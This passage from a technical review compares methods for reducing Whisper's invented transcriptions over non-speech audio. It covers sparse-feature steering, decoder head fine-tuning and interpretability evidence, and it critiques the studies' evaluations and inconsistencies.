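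Aparin's team compared this with a simpler method that doesn't use the dictionary. It computes the difference between the average activations of clips that fail and clips that don't, and adds this vector to every frame. The table gives false detection rates for each collection and word error rates on LibriSpeech.

| Setting | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM! | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, unchanged | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 5.1% |
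| Dictionary inserted, nothing shifted | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 5.2% |
| Difference of averages, α = 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5.3% |
| 100 features, α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 5.5% |
| 100 features, α = 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 98.4% |

The 100-feature shift at α = 1 lowered the average false detection rate from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate rose by 0.4 points. At α = 3, the model made almost no false detections, but it also transcribed almost nothing correctly. A low false detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model has improved.

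Part of the fall at α = 1 comes from the dictionary itself. Inserting it without shifting anything replaces each activation with an imperfect copy, and this cut the WHAM! rate from 0.51 to 0.36. With the dictionary already in place, the shift lowers the average rate from 0.30 to 0.11, a drop of about 63%. Aparin and colleagues say the WHAM! result needs further study. One possible explanation is that WHAM!'s café recordings contain faint, unintelligible voices, which a code limited to about 50 features per frame might drop in favour of louder sounds.

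The paper's main text and appendix disagree on several details. The main text gives the unchanged rates for Whisper with the dictionary inserted, but the appendix gives them for Whisper without it. Other results support the appendix. When Aparin's team shifted a single feature by only 0.5, the rates were 0.31, 0.23 and 0.36, almost the same as with the dictionary alone. The main text and appendix also give slightly different rates for FSD50K and WHAM!.

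A more serious disagreement is that the main text places the intervention at the last of the 12 encoder layers, while the appendix places it at the eighth. This matters because the June study found that the choice of layer greatly changes the results.

The team also chose its settings using the same three collections on which it reported results, and the best features came from FSD50K, one of the three, so the gains could be smaller on new kinds of noise. The simpler method was especially sensitive to which clips the team used to compute its vector. When the vector came from WHAM! clips, adding it at α = 3 raised false detections on all three collections, including WHAM! itself (from 0.51 to 0.57).

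### One fixed push on every frame

Shifting sparse features sounds more selective than adding a vector, but the equations show that the two are nearly the same. The dictionary's decoding step is linear, so

x̂(f + α·s) = x̂(f) + α·W_dec·s

The last term doesn't depend on the audio, so shifting the features adds the same vector to every frame, whether the frame contains a vowel, a siren or silence. The dictionary provides the direction of this vector and also replaces the original activation with its own reconstruction.

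The shift can also create strengths that never occur naturally. Subtracting 1 from an inactive feature gives −1, although the dictionary normally uses features only at zero or above. A fixed step of 1 is small relative to Whisper's strong music features, but it would more than cancel a feature that usually has a strength of 0.5.

### The June 2026 study

In their later study, Aparin and colleagues addressed the problem of step size by scaling each feature's shift to its usual strength:

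z′ = z + α·s ⊙ z̄

Here *z* is the list of feature strengths at a frame, z̄ holds each feature's average strength over a reference collection, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With α = 3, the method moves a chosen feature by 1.2 if its average strength is 0.4 and by 6 if its average is 2.

They also tried multiplying the strengths by α or 1/α, which leaves inactive features at zero. This protected speech recognition somewhat better when they changed many features, but reduced hallucinations less when they changed few. They chose addition because it can also change features that are inactive on a clip. As before, they add the same shift to every frame.

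The evaluation was more careful than AudioSAE's. The team selected features and tuned α on 61,896 non-speech clips and tested on 26,963 others, including all of UrbanSound8K. The test set kept FSD50K clips labelled speech, music or human, which make up about 4% of it, so a few correct transcripts may count as failures. The table shows the main results. AISHELL-1 contains Mandarin speech and is scored by character error rate because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

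| Model and intervention | Failure rate, all test clips | WER, LibriSpeech clean | WER, LibriSpeech other | Character error rate, AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, unchanged | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 26.98% |
| small, difference of averages, layer 12 | 65.55% | 3.53% | 8.75% | 32.95% |
| small, 25 features, layer 11 | 38.07% | 4.12% | 9.06% | 35.70% |
| small, 25 features, layer 12 | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 92.98% |
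| large-v3, unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 10.54% |
| large-v3, difference of averages, layer 32 | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 14.21% |
| large-v3, 10 features, layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 39.27% |
| large-v3, 10 features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 66.24% |

The dictionary method reduced failures far more than the difference of averages did. Both methods add a fixed vector, but they choose the vector and its size differently. The classifier's direction appears to be better, although the dictionary's copy also contributes to the reduction. Inserting the copy in large-v3 without any shift lowered the failure rate from 86.88% to 78.73%, averaged over the layers.

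Aparin and colleagues' best setting for Whisper small, steering layer 12, raised the word error rate on all three English test sets, although they state that steering consistently improves the model's English recognition. For large-v3, the abstract's figure of 27.33% comes from steering two layers at once. Steering layer 32 alone reached 29.03% with a much smaller loss in accuracy, so it seems the better choice.

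Steering an early layer can also produce a misleadingly good score on non-speech clips. After shifting 25 features at layer 1 of Whisper small, only 0.89% of these clips failed, but the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech was 124%.

### The damage to Chinese

The loss of accuracy on speech was small for English but large for Mandarin, although the abstract mentions only a small loss. At the settings with the fewest failures, the character error rate on AISHELL-1 rose from 26.98% to 92.98% for Whisper small, which leaves almost nothing usable, and from 10.54% to 66.24% for large-v3.

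The dictionary causes part of this even without steering. When Aparin's team inserted it without shifting any features, the error rate on AISHELL-1 rose to about 36% for small and 21% for large-v3, averaged over the layers. They attribute this to the dictionary's training audio, which contained no Chinese speech. If so, the dictionary would have few features for sounds specific to Mandarin, and its copy would lose those sounds. A dictionary trained on several languages might fix this part.

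The shift itself causes the rest of the damage, which is the considerably larger part. The team chose its features by comparing non-speech clips with each other, so the selection did nothing to avoid features that speech needs. The team monitored error rates in both languages when tuning α and *k*, but the settings it chose kept English transcription mostly intact and harmed Chinese much more. This is a serious drawback for a model that covers 99 languages.

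### Calm-Whisper changes the decoder instead

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in the decoder of Whisper large-v3. Each decoder layer has 20 self-attention heads, which let the decoder use the text it has already written. They switched off one head number at a time and measured how often Whisper wrote text for UrbanSound8K. Switching off head 1 lowered the rate by more than 30 points, and switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it from 99.97% to 24.10%. The word error rate on clean LibriSpeech rose from 2.12% to 3.57%.

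They then restored the heads and fine-tuned only these three numbers on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. After five passes, the model wrote text for 15.51% of the clips, and its word error rate was 2.19%. The number of invented outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. Fine-tuning the whole decoder for three passes eliminated nearly all invented text but raised the word error rate to 100%, much as strong steering did in AudioSAE.

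The paper attributes over 75% of the hallucinations to "3 of the 20 heads", but 20 is the number of heads in each decoder layer. The fine-tuning changed heads 1, 6 and 11 in all 32 layers, or 96 heads out of 640. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so the cause is less localised than the paper's wording suggests.

The June study compares its results with these:

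| Method (Whisper large-v3) | Rule for a failure | Rate on UrbanSound8K | WER, LibriSpeech clean | WER, LibriSpeech other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Any text | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Unchanged | Filter rule | 95.98% | 2.11% | 4.02% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads switched off | Any text | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads fine-tuned | Any text | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| 10 features shifted, layer 32 | Filter rule | 30.68% | 2.38% | 4.87% |
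| 10 features shifted, layers 26 and 32 | Filter rule | 19.88% | 3.70% | 7.58% |

The June study lists these rates in one column, but they are not on the same scale. For the unchanged model, the gap between 99.97% and 95.98% suggests that Whisper's filter would have caught the text in only about four clips out of 100. For a changed model such as Calm-Whisper, the filter rule could give a lower rate, because the filter would drop some of the remaining text, or a higher one, because the rule counts a confident empty transcript as a failure.

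The comparison also favors Calm-Whisper because Wang's team used UrbanSound8K to choose the heads and the number of passes and then reported results on the same clips, whereas Aparin's team kept UrbanSound8K for the final test. Even so, fine-tuning has the better record so far because it barely affected English recognition, though Wang's team didn't report results for Chinese.

### What the chosen features reveal about non-speech sounds

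Steering shows that the encoder's activations affect whether the output passes Whisper's filter. It shows much less about how the encoder represents particular sounds, because the classifier learned to predict Whisper's behaviour, not the kind of sound. The classifier might give a positive weight to a feature for steady hiss because hiss tends to trigger the word "so", or to a vowel feature because some noises resemble vowels.

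Neither study reports what the chosen features respond to. For large-v3 there are only ten per layer, so in an afternoon someone could listen to the clips that activate each one most strongly. Measuring how often the features are active on speech in several languages would also help, since it might predict the damage to Chinese transcription.

The classifiers are also weaker than the June study's phrase "linearly separable" suggests. Their AUC on the full test set, averaged over the encoder's layers, was between 0.74 and 0.80 when the training clips came from all three collections. If the scores of failing and non-failing clips follow bell curves of equal width and the two groups are equally large, an AUC of 0.80 means that the best cut-off classifies only about 72% of clips correctly. Accuracy generally improved with depth, and the last layers did better than these averages, which is why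 Aparin's team tuned the steering at the final layer.

The scores levelled off at 50 to 100 features, which suggests that a small part of the dictionary holds most of what the classifier can use, though the classifier still misses a good deal. The paper's conclusion gives a lower figure of 10 to 25 features, which is closer to the numbers chosen for steering than to the classification results.

Results also varied with the training audio. A classifier trained on MUSAN's noise clips and tested on WHAM! had an AUC of 0.46 on Whisper small's activations, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that it learned something about MUSAN's particular noises instead of a general sign that Whisper is about to invent text. Dictionary features seem to beat raw activations in only one comparison, on large-v3, and that result is uncertain. In that comparison, the raw-activation classifiers trained on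 FSD50K alone and on all the collections together have identical scores on all five test sets, which looks like a copying error.

Steering might also work simply by making Whisper less likely to write anything. Zolkepli tested fine-tuned models for this effect, using recordings of synthetic voices saying commonly hallucinated phrases. A Malay version of Whisper trained with extra non-speech audio wrote words on only 9.3% of the non-speech clips, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and deleted 58% of the clips with repeated speech.

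Across five models, the ones that wrote less over noise also tended to recover fewer phrases (a correlation of 0.63), although five models are too few to establish a trend. A model can improve on both measures. When Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 on non-speech clips and on spoken versions of the same phrases, the best model wrote words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. The steering studies tested recognition mostly on long, clearly spoken sentences, which is a weak test for this problem because a short "so" after a pause is much closer to the text Whisper produces over noise.

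### Encoder or decoder?

Aparin and colleagues take the success of steering as evidence that hallucinations are already reflected in the encoder's output and are not only a decoder problem. This must be true in a weak sense, because they ran the decoder without randomness and all its information about the audio comes from the encoder. The encoder's output therefore determines whether a clip fails, and a classifier with enough capacity could in principle predict every failure from it, even if the decoder were entirely at fault.

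Steering doesn't show where the error arises either, because changing the encoder's output can correct an error that arises in the decoder. For example, the encoder might represent the sound of a dishwasher perfectly well, while the decoder outputs "thank you" because of the captions it was trained on. Exaggerating the "no speech" signal in the encoder's output might still stop the decoder from writing.

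Zolkepli thinks the decoder is the more likely source of the text Whisper writes for noise. He describes it as a language model that produces familiar text when the audio contains little usable information. Wang's comparison with another recogniser, Conformer-CTC-Large, is consistent with this. That model has no decoder that predicts each word from the previous ones, and it wrote text for only 13.52% of the UrbanSound8K clips. But it was also trained on different data, so the decoder may not explain the difference.

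*Beyond Transcription* provides more direct evidence. It used 400 speech clips and 400 non-speech clips, focusing on non-speech clips that large-v3 transcribed as coherent words. Linear classifiers on the decoder's activations told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy at layers 10 to 28. This suggests that the decoder receives information about the absence of speech but writes text anyway.

The classifiers read the decoder's state at the last token, after it had written the whole transcript, so the state could reflect the text itself, such as whether it was a short stock phrase or a long sentence from an audiobook. The researchers matched transcript lengths in a related experiment on recognition errors but don't mention doing so in this one. Classifying the state before the decoder writes the first word would give better evidence.

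The same researchers also passed the output of intermediate encoder layers directly to the decoder. With layers 0 to 22, the decoder mostly wrote nothing or stray punctuation. With layers 20 to 27, it sometimes wrote a grammatical sentence that began like the recording and then diverged from it. For example, it transcribed a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." So the decoder can invent fluent text when the encoder has only partly processed the audio, which supports Zolkepli's account. But uninformative input doesn't always lead to invented text, since the decoder mostly wrote none when given output from the earliest layers.

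The roles of the encoder and decoder are also less distinct than these explanations assume. In another experiment, the researchers used sentences in which Whisper had replaced an unexpected word with a likelier one, such as "white rice" for "white lice". Replacing the activations of single encoder components with those from white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of 153 cases, and doing the same in the decoder restored it in 126. Expectations about language therefore seem to affect the encoder too, and some of Whisper's tendency to produce familiar phrases might arise there.

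Repetition, another common failure, is easier to locate in the model. *Beyond Transcription* traced it to the decoder's cross-attention, which reads the encoder's output. Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 with activations from a normal recording stopped the loops in 76% of 102 utterances, and doing the same for a single head in layer 18 could stop them in 78.1%. Changing the decoder's self-attention had no measurable effect. Those utterances contained speech, so the result doesn't contradict Calm-Whisper, which changed self-attention to stop invented text over noise.

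Zolkepli measured both failures in large-v3 and in Whisper turbo, a version of large-v3 with 4 decoder layers instead of 32. Turbo wrote words on 59.5% of the room-tone clips and 96.7% of the music clips, compared with 61.9% and 97.0% for large-v3, so Whisper can invent text over non-speech audio without most of its decoder layers. Loops were much more common in turbo. In clips where a sound or word repeats a known number of times, the worst 5% of turbo's transcripts had at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio, while large-v3 had no excess repeats at the same percentile.

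One would expect this if loops depend on decoder depth and invented text depends on something the two models share. The shared factor could be the encoder or a learned tendency to output captions, which four decoder layers may be enough to store. Running turbo's decoder on large-v3's encoder output, with and without steering, would help distinguish these two explanations.
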